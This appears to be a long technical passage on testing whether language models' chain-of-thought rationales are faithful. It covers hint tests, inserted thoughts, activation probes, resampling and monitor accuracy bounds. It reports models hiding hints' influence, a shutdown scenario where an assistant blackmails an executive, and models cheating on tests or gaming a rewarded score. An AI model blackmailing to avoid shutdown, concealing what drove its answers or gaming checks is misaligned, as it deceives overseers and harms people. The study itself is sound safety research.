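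The models did not need a rationale to spot an anachronism, but they often followed a misleading one. A wrong rationale's large effect on the answer therefore shows that the arrow from Z to A exists, but not that the model's own rationale produced its original answer. Normally the prompt and the rationale favour the same option. An edit that makes them conflict shows which one the model follows when they disagree, which may never happen in ordinary runs.

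### Hint tests

Hint tests change the prompt instead of the rationale. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a question and record its answer.
2. Run it again with a hint that favours a particular wrong option.
3. Keep the runs in which the answer switched to that option.
4. Calculate the share of these runs in which the rationale acknowledges the hint.

This tests completeness, because a complete rationale should contain all the information the prompt gives about the answer. A rationale that ends by naming the hinted option makes I(X;A|Z) close to zero even if it never mentions the hint. Checking whether the rationale mentions the hint is a stricter test, because the rationale must then give the cause of the choice as well as the choice.

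Young recounts the method's history. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. These features changed models' answers, but the models' rationales did not mention the features. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hints. When a hint influenced an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

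Young's tests, described at the start of the first section, used the same six kinds of hints on open-weight reasoning models released up to early 2026. On average, hints changed 20.2% of MiniMax-M2.5's answers, the lowest rate, and 44.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's, the highest. The mention rates come from two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

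| Hint | Switched answers | Mentioned, Claude Sonnet 4 | Mentioned, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata containing an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

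The professor's opinion has the highest mention rate in the search for phrases but the second-lowest according to the judge. The search counts a rationale that brings up the professor and then argues from the facts, whereas the judge looked for reasoning that relied on the professor. The choice of method also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B comes first in the search (98.9%) and seventh according to the judge (68.3%).

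The wording of hints also affects how often a model acknowledges them. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in Young's tests, almost twice the 2025 figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the hosted model. Mention rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the hints and the judge are the same.

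A model with a high mention rate can still follow many hints without mentioning them. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned hints much more often than Seed-1.6-Flash, the model with the lowest mention rate, but it also followed them about twice as often. Multiplying the share of switched answers by the share without a mention gives roughly 14% of hinted runs for both models. An evaluator should report both how often a model follows hints and how often it mentions them.

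*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a wrapper around a deterministic model has a mention rate of 1 if a second model correctly recognises whether the explanation credits the hint. The wrapper can therefore achieve a perfect rate without changing how the model itself writes rationales.

Chance switches distort the rate in the other direction. Suppose 12% of hinted runs switch to the target option, but 3% of repeated runs without a hint also do. About a quarter of the switches would then have happened anyway, and their rationales had no influence from the hint to mention. Repeating the unhinted run several times would show how often such switches occur.

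### How strongly a hint pulls

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured how hints affected the whole distribution of answers. They tested three small reasoning models, each on 800 pairs of a question and a suggested option, with 200 or 500 runs for each pair and type of hint. Each hint was a statement that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought the suggested option was the answer.

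On average, a hint raised the log-odds of the suggested option, ln(p/(1−p)), by about the same amount for any starting probability between 0.1 and 0.9. An increase of 1, for example, would raise a probability of 0.1 to 0.23, 0.5 to 0.73 and 0.9 to 0.96. The ratios between the other options' probabilities stayed about the same. The professor had the most influence, and the friend and the dog had almost equal influence.

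An ordinary hint test would probably miss the rise in the suggested option's probability from 0.1 to 0.23, because the model is still unlikely to choose it. The KL divergence between the model's answer distributions with and without the hint would show it. Guo and colleagues report a divergence of 0.94 nats for one question with a professor's hint.

They also told two of the models how often the source of the hint was right. On a question with four options, a hint from a source that is right 25% of the time gives no information, and a hint from a source that is never right is evidence against the suggested option. The models still moved substantially towards the suggested option in both cases. This part of the experiment measures only the use of hints. If a model wrote in its rationale that it trusted the dog, the rationale would pass a test for mentions, even though the dog's opinion is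 a bad reason.

Hint tests and mistake tests can also produce conflicting results for the same model. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples in which a model trained with a reward based on inserted mistakes still switched to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Inserting mistakes tests whether the rationale is necessary to the answer, but a necessary rationale can still omit something that influenced the answer. A rationale may also mention a hint that had no influence, so Jia and colleagues alter the hint itself to test whether it affected the answer.

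### Thoughts inserted into the reasoning

In an injection experiment, the evaluator writes a thought into the model's reasoning, and the model continues as if it had written the thought itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on three open-weight models, using 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, the researchers chose an item that the models almost always included, here Einstein.

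The inserted thoughts contained an instruction to leave that item out and a reason for doing so. The reason was hatred of humans in the extreme version and something milder in the plausible version, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. The researchers generated 15,000 lists without an insertion and 30,000 with one, then asked the model why the item was missing.

| Model | Listed, no insertion | Listed, extreme | Listed, plausible | Disclosed, extreme | Disclosed, plausible |
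|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Since the request stayed the same, the inserted thought must have caused the drop. A large amount of information flowed from that part of the rationale to the answer. But the thought was a direct order to leave something out, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary reasons have as much influence.

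When asked, the models rarely named the thought and gave other explanations, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields. In a case study, the model attributed the omission to the user when the instruction was in the user's prompt, but treated the omission as its own decision when the same instruction was in the reasoning.

The disclosure rates cover 30,000 follow-up questions, which is the total number of lists with an insertion, so they apparently include lists that still contained the item. If none of those counted as disclosures, DeepSeek-R1's rate among lists that changed would be about 63% (35.3/56.4) for plausible thoughts and still only 7% for extreme ones. Many chat systems delete earlier reasoning before the next question, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check that the model can still read the thought it is supposed to disclose.

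The follow-up explanation is a rationale written after the answer, so it could not have influenced the list. The original reasoning contained the inserted thought, so a monitor reading it would have found the cause, but a user who asked the model for an explanation usually would not.

### Answers readable before the reasoning

An answer can also be largely settled before the model writes any reasoning. To test for this, Cox and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged the activations separately for runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no", and used the difference between the two averages as the direction for a probe. The more closely a new activation aligned with this direction, the more strongly the probe predicted "yes".

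They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. For every model, the AUC was at least 0.98 on the anachronism and social judgement tasks, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on questions about sports. It was lowest, between 0.69 and 0.88, on logical deduction, where accuracy also depended most on reasoning.

The model computes these activations from the prompt, so the probe measures information that a very simple classifier can use, not new information. A high AUC does not prove that the later reasoning had no effect, because on an easy question the reasoning may reach the same answer again.

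For this reason, Cox and colleagues also changed the activations. They steered the model by adding a multiple of the "yes" or "no" direction at every token it wrote. This often reversed correct answers, and more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Random directions also reversed some answers, since a model that can no longer reason properly will guess, and guessing changes about half of yes-or-no answers.

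The reasoning often changed along with the answer. In one case, the unsteered model correctly rejected a sentence about Lionel Messi playing basketball. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In other cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. These cases suggest that an early inclination can change the answer by changing the written reasoning, as with Messi, but can also change it without doing so.

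The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have directly affected the choice of option. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a simple push towards one option would not explain the invented premises. A stricter test would stop steering just before the answer. In one model trained to reason at length, the probe predicted answers with some success, but steering rarely changed them.

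Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tracked nine models' reasoning on seven benchmarks. After each step, they converted the hidden state into token probabilities, as if the model were about to answer, and checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They compared this with whether the text had already stated the answer, and the two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the step hardly changed the probability computed from the hidden state, which suggests that the model had already settled on an answer.

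A good argument often reaches its conclusion only at the end, so such a mismatch isn't necessarily a fault. The intervention is more informative. When Li and colleagues replaced these steps with unrelated text, accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 0.2 percentage points. Replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced accuracy more. This is good evidence that many late steps don't affect whether the answer is correct.

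### Two steps that each suffice

Cutting redundant wires one at a time hid their effect in an earlier example, and redundant steps in a rationale cause the same problem. Suppose a rationale for the ticket question contains two steps:

1. 12 × 7 = 84.
2. Check: 10 × 7 + 2 × 7 = 84.

Suppose also that either step is enough for the model to answer 84 with near certainty:

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Probability of answering 84 |
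|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.98 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.98 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.98 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.08 |

Changing either step alone has no effect, but changing both lowers the probability by 0.9. A test that edits only one step at a time would wrongly classify both as irrelevant.

The true-thinking score proposed by Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deals with this by testing each step twice. The edits add small random amounts to the numbers in the text. One test alters the step while the earlier steps are intact, and the other alters it while the earlier steps are altered as well. The score is

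½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|),

where each change is the difference the edit makes to the probability of the original answer. For step 2, the changes are 0.98 − 0.98 = 0 and 0.98 − 0.08 = 0.9, so the score is 0.45.

Zhao and colleagues describe such steps as connected by "or", since either suffices. Steps connected by "and" are all needed, so altering any one changes the answer. A test that keeps only the earlier steps intact detects "and" steps but can miss "or" steps.

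The researchers ask for an answer right after the step under test, so later steps can't affect it. Step 1 therefore gets the full 0.9 if altering it alone leaves the model with a probability of 0.08. Two statements that would be interchangeable in the finished text can get different scores because of their order.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On competition mathematics problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of steps in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the Nemotron model's accuracy, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

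This supports the view that models write many unnecessary steps. But steps with low individual scores can still have a large effect together. If 200 steps each raised the probability of the answer by 0.005, together they would raise it from 0 to 1.

### Mistakes the model corrects

Suppose an evaluator changes the first step of the ticket solution to "12 × 7 = 74". The model then corrects the product to 84 and gives the same answer as before. A mistake test would count this as a sign that the model ignores its rationale, although the model must have processed the false step to correct it.

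The remedy is to read what the model wrote after the edit. If the correction is in the text, the complete new rationale still accounts for the answer. If the text carries the mistake through to 74 but the model answers 84, something outside the rationale produced the answer, so the rationale is incomplete. To test for this second case, the evaluator can carry the mistake through the whole rationale and ask for the answer without letting the model write any more.

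Even when nobody has edited the rationale, a model can reason incorrectly and still answer correctly. In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) checked 50 rationales from Llama 3.1 8B by hand for each of six datasets. Incorrect reasoning preceded a correct answer in 7 cases on one set of logic problems and 17 on another, but in at most one case on each of the other four datasets. An analysis of gradients suggested that the rationale had less influence on the answer in those cases, and the researchers conclude that the model had retrieved the missing facts from the question. Some of the correct answers may also be luck, since a faulty argument about a true-or-false question can easily reach the right conclusion.

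Users would generally prefer a model that recovers from mistakes. Cox and colleagues make the same point, but still count silently returning to a known answer as unfaithful. A high score on a mistake test can mean that a model is easily misled, so evaluators should not treat it as good in itself.

### Hints that nudge the reasoning

Hint tests rely on the assumption that a rationale should mention whatever influenced the answer. But a hint may influence many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, without ever serving as a premise. *Thought Branches* tests this by moving reasoning written with a hint into a prompt without one. The researchers chose 40 questions for which a professor's hint clearly changed the answers of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and for each question they picked one rationale that reached the hinted answer without mentioning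 the hint. They pasted the rationale's first sentence, then its first two sentences, and so on, after the prompt without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times from each point.

The share of hinted answers rose as the pasted text got longer, usually gradually rather than at a single sentence. The word "Wait", which often introduces rechecking, appeared 30% less often in the hinted reasoning. The text therefore carried at least part of the hint's influence, as Zaman and Srivastava also found for hints from professors. If pasting the whole rationale reproduced the hint's full effect, I(X;A|Z) would be zero for that hint, even though no sentence mentions the hint.

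*Thought Branches* describes such reasoning as genuine but biased, not as a false story about a decision already made. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's view that a rationale can leave out an influence without being false. But a monitor reading the rationale would still not learn that the professor's opinion had made the difference, and would find no false sentence to object to.

### Edits the model would never write

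A model may ignore or be confused by an edit it would never have written, as with a rationale borrowed from another prompt. *Thought Branches* compares such edits with resampling, in which the researcher has the model rewrite a sentence many times and selects versions with the desired meaning.

The test used a scenario in which an AI assistant is about to be shut down and finds evidence that the executive responsible is having an affair. In some runs, the assistant blackmails the executive. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into its reasoning. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other models or runs changed the rate of blackmail very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. In 24.5% of cases, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4% for resampled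 ones.

A small effect from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores its reasoning. Handwritten text can also have a very large effect, as the instruction to leave out Einstein did. The size and direction of the error depend on the text and the model.

Resampling also helps when a model restores an idea that someone has removed. *Thought Branches* repeats the resampling until the idea no longer appears in the rest of the rationale, then measures the effect on the answer. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence. Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect. When the researchers resampled only once, all types of sentences looked about equally important.

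Resampling works poorly for steps that a model almost always writes the same way. If a model writes "12 × 7 = 84" in 99% of runs, it takes about 100 attempts to get one alternative. A model that always picks the most probable token never produces one, so only an edit can show how its answer depends on that step. Resampled sentences with the same general meaning can also differ in other ways, so their effect may not come from the meaning the researcher selected. Resampling also requires more runs than editing. With 100 continuations per sentence, a 50-sentence rationale takes 5,000 runs, compared with 50 for a single edit of each sentence.

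It makes sense to resample first, which measures how the answer depends on text the model itself writes, and then to edit only the steps that never vary. For each of those steps, the evaluator can try several edits that fit the surrounding text. If the answer changes to match every edit, the model very probably reads the step. If it matches none, the evaluator still has to check whether the continuation corrects the edit or the rationale states the same fact elsewhere before concluding that the model ignores the step.

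## Comparing dependence scores with causal tests

Editing tests take many runs, so evaluators would like to replace them with a score that takes less computation. They should first try the score on cases where another test has already shown whether the rationale mattered. Several research groups have made such comparisons, with mixed results.

### Acknowledged hints

Jia and colleagues compared their scores with a hint test. They gave hinted questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, and kept only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. They then used four language models to judge whether each rationale acknowledged the hint's influence. By this measure, the acknowledgement rate was 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for the DeepSeek model, so Jia and colleagues treated Qwen3-8B as the more faithful of the two.

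Three scores ranked the models in the same order: the answer's entropy for a separate reader, and the prompt's and rationale's shares of the gradient. The KL score for necessity, which compares the answer distributions with and without access to the rationale, ranked them in the opposite order. Blocking the rationale changed Qwen3-8B's answers less than the DeepSeek model's. All these differences were statistically significant.

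Near-certain answers can distort a KL score enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each choose between two options, and blocking the rationale has these effects:

| | Probability of the answer with the rationale | With the rationale blocked | Preferred option | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain model | 0.7 | 0.3 | Changes | 0.34 nats |
| Certain model | 0.999 | 0.6 | Stays the same | 0.50 nats |

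The original answer's probability falls by about 0.4 in both models. Only the uncertain model changes its answer, but the certain model gets the higher score. In the uncertain model, the original answer contributes 0.59 nats to the sum and the other option contributes −0.25. In the certain model, the other option started with almost no probability, so it offsets almost none of the original answer's contribution.

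Very small probabilities can also dominate an average KL score, as an earlier section showed, so the score can reflect how certain a model is more than how much it uses its rationale. Jia and colleagues do not show that this caused the reversed ranking on the science questions.

Another possible explanation is that the KL score measures necessity correctly, while the judges look for acknowledgment of the hint, which is a sign of completeness. Blocking the rationale leaves the hint in the prompt, where the model can still follow it, so the answer may barely change even if the rationale acknowledged the hint.

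Comparing only two models provides weak evidence that a score is valid. A score unrelated to faithfulness would rank two models correctly half the time, but five models only 1 time in 120. The significance tests show only that the scores differ between the models, which also differ in size and training. If one model writes longer rationales, length alone could increase the rationale's share of the gradient. A better check would compare rationales from the same model that do and do not acknowledge the hint, using the judges' existing verdicts as labels.

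### Shared features

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a correlational score with a causal one on a larger scale. The scores describe a model's hidden states, which are lists of thousands of numbers that rarely have a clear meaning individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a very long list. One autoencoder in the study had about 16,000 features, with about 105 active at a time. Many features match a recognisable concept, such as Chinese names spelled in the Latin alphabet.

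The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model for an answer without reasoning, and record which features are active when it answers.
2. Let the model reason first, and record the active features at the same point.
3. Measure the overlap between the two sets of features.
4. Subtract the shared features from the hidden state in the run without reasoning, and measure how much the answer's probability falls.

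Wang and colleagues did this at each layer of five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of questions about mathematics, logic and science. Overlap was generally high, but it poorly predicted the effect of deleting the shared features. They called an overlap or an effect high if it was above the median for its dataset, so about half of all cases had a high effect. Among cases with high overlap, 54% had a high effect, so the lift, which is the ratio of these two rates, was only 0.54/0.50 = 1.08.

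They also checked that the deletion did not simply disrupt the model. Deleting the same number of random unshared features had almost no effect. When they spared the features that encode the answer letters, 99.7% of the effect remained. Deleting the strongest features, shared or not, had a slightly larger effect than deleting the shared ones, so the shared features probably include most of the strong ones.

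The effect also varied by model and layer. On the logic questions, the answer's probability fell by an average of 0.64 in Qwen3-8B and 0.15 in Llama-3.1-8B, and neighbouring layers of the Llama model differed by up to 0.3. An evaluator who tested only one layer of that model could therefore reach a very different verdict depending on which layer they chose.

The researchers included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. This keeps accuracy gains from affecting the comparison, but it leaves out the questions where the rationale most clearly mattered because reasoning changed the answer.

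A more basic limit is that the causal score cannot distinguish the bypass from the relay. A model that bypasses its rationale works out the answer from the prompt in both runs, probably using much the same features each time. Deleting those features would greatly lower the answer's probability, so the model would get a high causal score even though its rationale had no effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they deleted the shared features in the run with reasoning. This shows that the answer depends on the hidden state, but not that the state's content came from the rationale. They describe their measure as one of causally important features that the two runs share, and do not claim to have settled what faithfulness is.

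The study is therefore good evidence that similarity between hidden states doesn't establish causal importance, but much less evidence about which rationales are faithful.

### Labels from human readers

To test a detector on individual rationales, one needs a label for each rationale. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, collected more than 1,000 rationales from four models, with questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts labelled them in three rounds:

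1. Each expert decided independently whether a rationale was faithful, how confident they were, and which steps were at fault.
2. The two discussed the cases on which they disagreed or had little confidence.
3. They checked each other's labels and discarded any case they could not resolve.

The experts looked for two kinds of fault: post-hoc reasoning, which justifies an answer the model had already settled on, and spurious chains, whose steps do not connect the question to the answer. The most common sign of a fault was a skipped step. After the experts had discussed the hard cases and dropped the unresolved ones, their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.81 and 0.97 in the four subjects.

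Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the experts could not observe how the model reached its answer, and they use visible signs in the text as a substitute. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings therefore applies. A rationale that skips a step may look bad even if the model used every word of it, and a smooth one may have had no effect on the answer.

They tested eleven detection methods and measured success by F1, which combines the share of flagged rationales that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful ones that the method flagged. A perfect score is 100. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

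| Method | Logic | Misconceptions | Algebra | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.4 | 42.7 | 37.4 | 43.8 |
| Inserted mistakes | 47.9 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 51.6 |
| Early cutting | 48.6 | 52.6 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Answer tracing (from probabilities) | 45.9 | 50.5 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| Information gain (from probabilities) | 51.2 | 40.5 | 20.2 | 9.5 |
| Language model judging the whole rationale | 77.7 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 79.2 |

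About a third of the rationales were unfaithful, so flagging every rationale as unfaithful would give an F1 of about 50 on the whole set. Many of the methods did no better. Inserting mistakes worked best on algebra, where each step depends on the last. The judge was the most successful method for this model, but its F1 was lower, between 41.6 and 71.2, for rationales from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

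The judge also had an advantage because it reads the text for signs of bad reasoning, much as the experts did. Its lead shows that it agrees with expert readers, but it may not detect causes better than an experiment would.

### Wrong answers and unfaithful rationales

The benchmark also shows how loosely correctness and faithfulness are related. In Shen and colleagues' count, the labels were divided as follows:

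| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

The mutual information between correctness and the label is only about 0.06 bits, while the label's entropy is 0.91 bits. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of a faithful rationale. Even so, a score that only detects wrong answers will appear to detect some unfaithfulness, which can mislead someone validating the score.

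In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) looked for this effect in a later release of the data, whose labels had changed considerably. Only 107 correct answers now had unfaithful rationales, and wrong answers accounted for 69% of unfaithful rationales, up from 52% in the original count. The documentation also had the codes for correct and incorrect answers reversed, an error the maintainers have since fixed.

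The researchers measured each signal by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful rationale scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Signal | All answers | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.70 | – | – |
| Answer tracing by removing steps | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

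The step-removal score is the average change in the answer's probability when the evaluator removes each step in turn. A large change is supposed to indicate faithfulness. The score's AUC of 0.35 means that the unfaithful rationale scored higher than the faithful one in about 65% of pairs, so using the score to certify rationales would have favoured the unfaithful ones.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem scores low because it can find the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that could not have reached the answer unaided depends more on the text. On this reading, the score measures a kind of dependence, how much the model needs its rationale, but the experts were labelling something else. The experts probably also knew which answers were correct, so their labels may partly reflect correctness.

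To get labels without human readers, the researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a hint towards the correct answer. The unfaithful examples were the cases in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. The step-removal score again tended to rank unfaithful rationales above faithful ones, with AUCs of 0.39 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.25 for Qwen-2.5-7B. However, the faithful rationales came from questions that the models had solved without help, for which removing a step should matter less. Some of the switches were also luck, since the Llama model solved 59% of its supposedly hint-dependent questions on another attempt without the hint.

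### Models with known faults

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) measures how well existing faithfulness scores agree. Agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because two scores can share the same bias. A stronger approach is to test the scores on a model built with known faults.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested these metrics by changing what models believe. For example, they might give one copy of a model the false belief that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy the false belief that London is. When asked whether Paris is the capital, both copies should say no, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good metric should give the faithful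 explanation a higher score, and guessing would succeed half the time.

No score was significantly better than guessing for both models on all four tasks. On fact-checking questions, the test that replaces the rationale with filler was correct 82% of the time for Qwen-2.5-7B but only 28% of the time for Gemma-2-9B. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases, but the difference was significant in only five.

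The results also favour measuring probabilities over counting changed answers. When the filler test on Qwen-2.5-7B recorded only whether the answer changed, its success rate fell from 82% to under 1%. Replacing either explanation usually left the answer the same, and a tie counted as a failure.

The edits did not always plant the intended beliefs. On analogy questions, the edited models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the unfaithful one in more than half of cases. The researchers also wrote most of the explanations. An explanation counted as faithful if it matched the planted belief, whether or not its text influenced the answer.

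For the faulty versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think described earlier, Liu and colleagues used 5,000 training examples for each of three tasks. They predicted a different pattern of scores for each version:

| Version | Removing the rationale | Paraphrasing it | Replacing it with unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | High | Near zero | High |
| Reasoning in a code | High | Negative | High |
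| Text about an unrelated problem | High | Near zero | Near zero |
| Correct answer given in the prompt | Near zero | No prediction | No prediction |

Each score detected the fault it was meant to detect, but the signals developed at different speeds. Sensitivity to paraphrase was clearest early in training and then weakened, especially on one task. It was also hard to teach the models to reason in code or write about another problem without losing accuracy, which may explain some departures from the predicted pattern. Liu and colleagues assumed that the ordinary version's reasoning was sound but could not verify it.

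A planted fault may also differ from faults that arise naturally. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models to justify an answer they had been given, then trained probes to distinguish the resulting hidden states from those of real solutions. The probes succeeded in all seven models. The researchers then tested the probes from two of the models on rationales with human labels, but found no significant success. Probes trained on cases where a hint changed the model's answer did somewhat better. They identified unfaithful rationales for wrong answers in Llama, with an average AUC of 0.62, but not in Qwen.

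### Controls an evaluator can build

An evaluator can also build controls without training a model, by changing how the parts of the system connect. The correct scores then follow from the design:

| Control | I(Z;A) | I(Z;A\|X) | Effect of editing the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers without seeing the rationale | Often high | 0 | None |
| The model writes the rationale to fit its answer | High | Up to H(A\|X) | None |
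| A second model answers from the rationale alone, which contains a coin toss | At least 1 bit | 1 bit | The answer follows the edit |
| The evaluator shuffles rationales among runs of the same prompt | Often high | 0 | Not applicable |

To simulate a model that ignores its rationale, the evaluator has a model write a rationale Z for a prompt X, then has it produce the answer A in a separate run without the rationale. Z and A may still favour the same option because they share a prompt, but they are independent given that prompt. The true value of I(Z;A|X) is therefore zero, and a clearly positive estimate must be an error.

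This control works for estimators that use a log, but not for scores that feed the rationale back into the model, because the model would then read a text it never saw when answering. To test blocked attention, gradients or edits, the evaluator needs a model that has the rationale in its context but ignores it, which usually requires training. Liu and colleagues' version that writes about an unrelated problem comes close, since the content of that text should not affect the answer.

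A rationale written to fit the answer is a harder case, because I(Z;A|X) can be as high as H(A|X) and a good estimator should return that high value. This control therefore shows how high a dependence score can get when the rationale has no influence on the answer. If the evaluator pastes such a rationale in front of the answer, the model may copy its conclusion, which would make scores based on the model's own probabilities high too.

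As a control, the evaluator can build a model that must depend on its rationale by giving the rationale to a second model that never sees the question. The rationale has to vary between runs of the same prompt, or I(Z;A|X) will be zero, as in the relay. In the ticket question, a coin toss could set the price in the rationale at 7 or 8 dollars, and the second model would multiply it by 12. If it always multiplies correctly, its answer is 84 or 96 and the true score is 1 bit. An embedding that loses the difference between 7 and 8 would miss this bit, so the control tests more than whether the estimator can find a stated conclusion.

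The evaluator can also weaken the dependence by a known amount. If a program swaps the answers 84 and 96 in a random 10% of runs, the true value falls to 0.53 bits, and if it swaps them in a random half, the value falls to zero. An estimator that tracks these changes is more trustworthy than one that only distinguishes full dependence from none.

When the rationales are shuffled, estimators that learn from the data should give a value near zero. Scores that use the model's fixed probabilities should average zero or less, because the shuffled answers are no more likely after their new rationales than after the other rationales.

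All controls should use the same prompts, answer format, number of runs and estimator settings as the real test. Suppose the real model scores 0.3 bits. If the control with discarded rationales scores 0.25 bits, the real score may be almost entirely error. If that control scores 0.01 bits and the coin-toss control scores 0.95, the 0.3 bits probably reflect real dependence.

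## Training a model to raise the score

The controls in the previous section test a score on models that weren't trained to raise it. A developer can also use the score as a training reward, hoping that rationales will become more informative. Training may then raise the score without making the rationales more useful, so developers need to know what a higher score guarantees.

### What a monitor can gain

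Anwar and colleagues study a monitor that watches for some property of the answer, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. In this section, Y stands for that property instead of the correct answer. They compare two ideal monitors, one that sees only the prompt and one that also reads the rationale. Reading the rationale raises accuracy by at most

√(2 I(Y;Z|X)), with the information in nats.

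The proof has four steps:

1. Without the rationale, the best guess is the likeliest value of Y given the prompt, and its accuracy is the probability of that value. With the rationale, the same holds for the updated probabilities.
2. The gain from one rationale is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, this sum is at most √(2D), where D is the KL divergence between them.
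4. The average of D over prompts and rationales is I(Y;Z|X), and an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

If I(Y;Z|X) is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. Step 2 is looser than it needs to be, because any increase in one probability must be offset by decreases in others. The gain therefore cannot exceed half the sum of the absolute changes, which tightens the limit to 10 points.

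A second result gives the least information that a given accuracy requires. Suppose Y is a yes-or-no property, and the prompt leaves both values equally likely. A monitor with accuracy p then needs at least 1 − h(p) bits from the rationale, where h(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p:

| Accuracy | Information needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.119 bits |
| 90% | 0.531 bits |
| 99% | 0.919 bits |

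These figures apply only to an even split between cheating and honest runs. If a model cheats in 5% of its runs, a monitor that never flags cheating is right 95% of the time without any information.

The quantity that developers can reward is I(Z;A|X), which concerns the whole answer. When Y depends only on the prompt and the answer, it splits into two parts:

I(Z;A|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(Z;A|X,Y).

Suppose a coding model tosses one coin to decide whether to cheat and another to choose between two kinds of loop, and states only the loop choice in its rationale. I(Z;A|X) is 1 bit, but all of that information is about the loop, so it doesn't help a monitor detect cheating. A positive value is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the rationale to help the monitor. A model rewarded for the score could even raise it by making more arbitrary choices like this and stating them.

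Anwar and colleagues also prove that if training only adds text to the rationales and I(Z;A|X) rises, an ideal monitor will predict every property of the answer at least as well as before, and at least one property better. But training can also delete text, and the property the monitor predicts better may be the kind of loop in the answer. The researchers warn that the score can rise without the rationales improving in this way.

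Real monitors fall short of the ideal because they may misjudge which answer the rationale will lead to or whether that answer has the property. If G and E are the average KL divergences for these two errors, the loss in accuracy is at most √(2(G + E)). Training a model to raise I(Z;A|X) doesn't necessarily reduce either error.

### Rewarding the score

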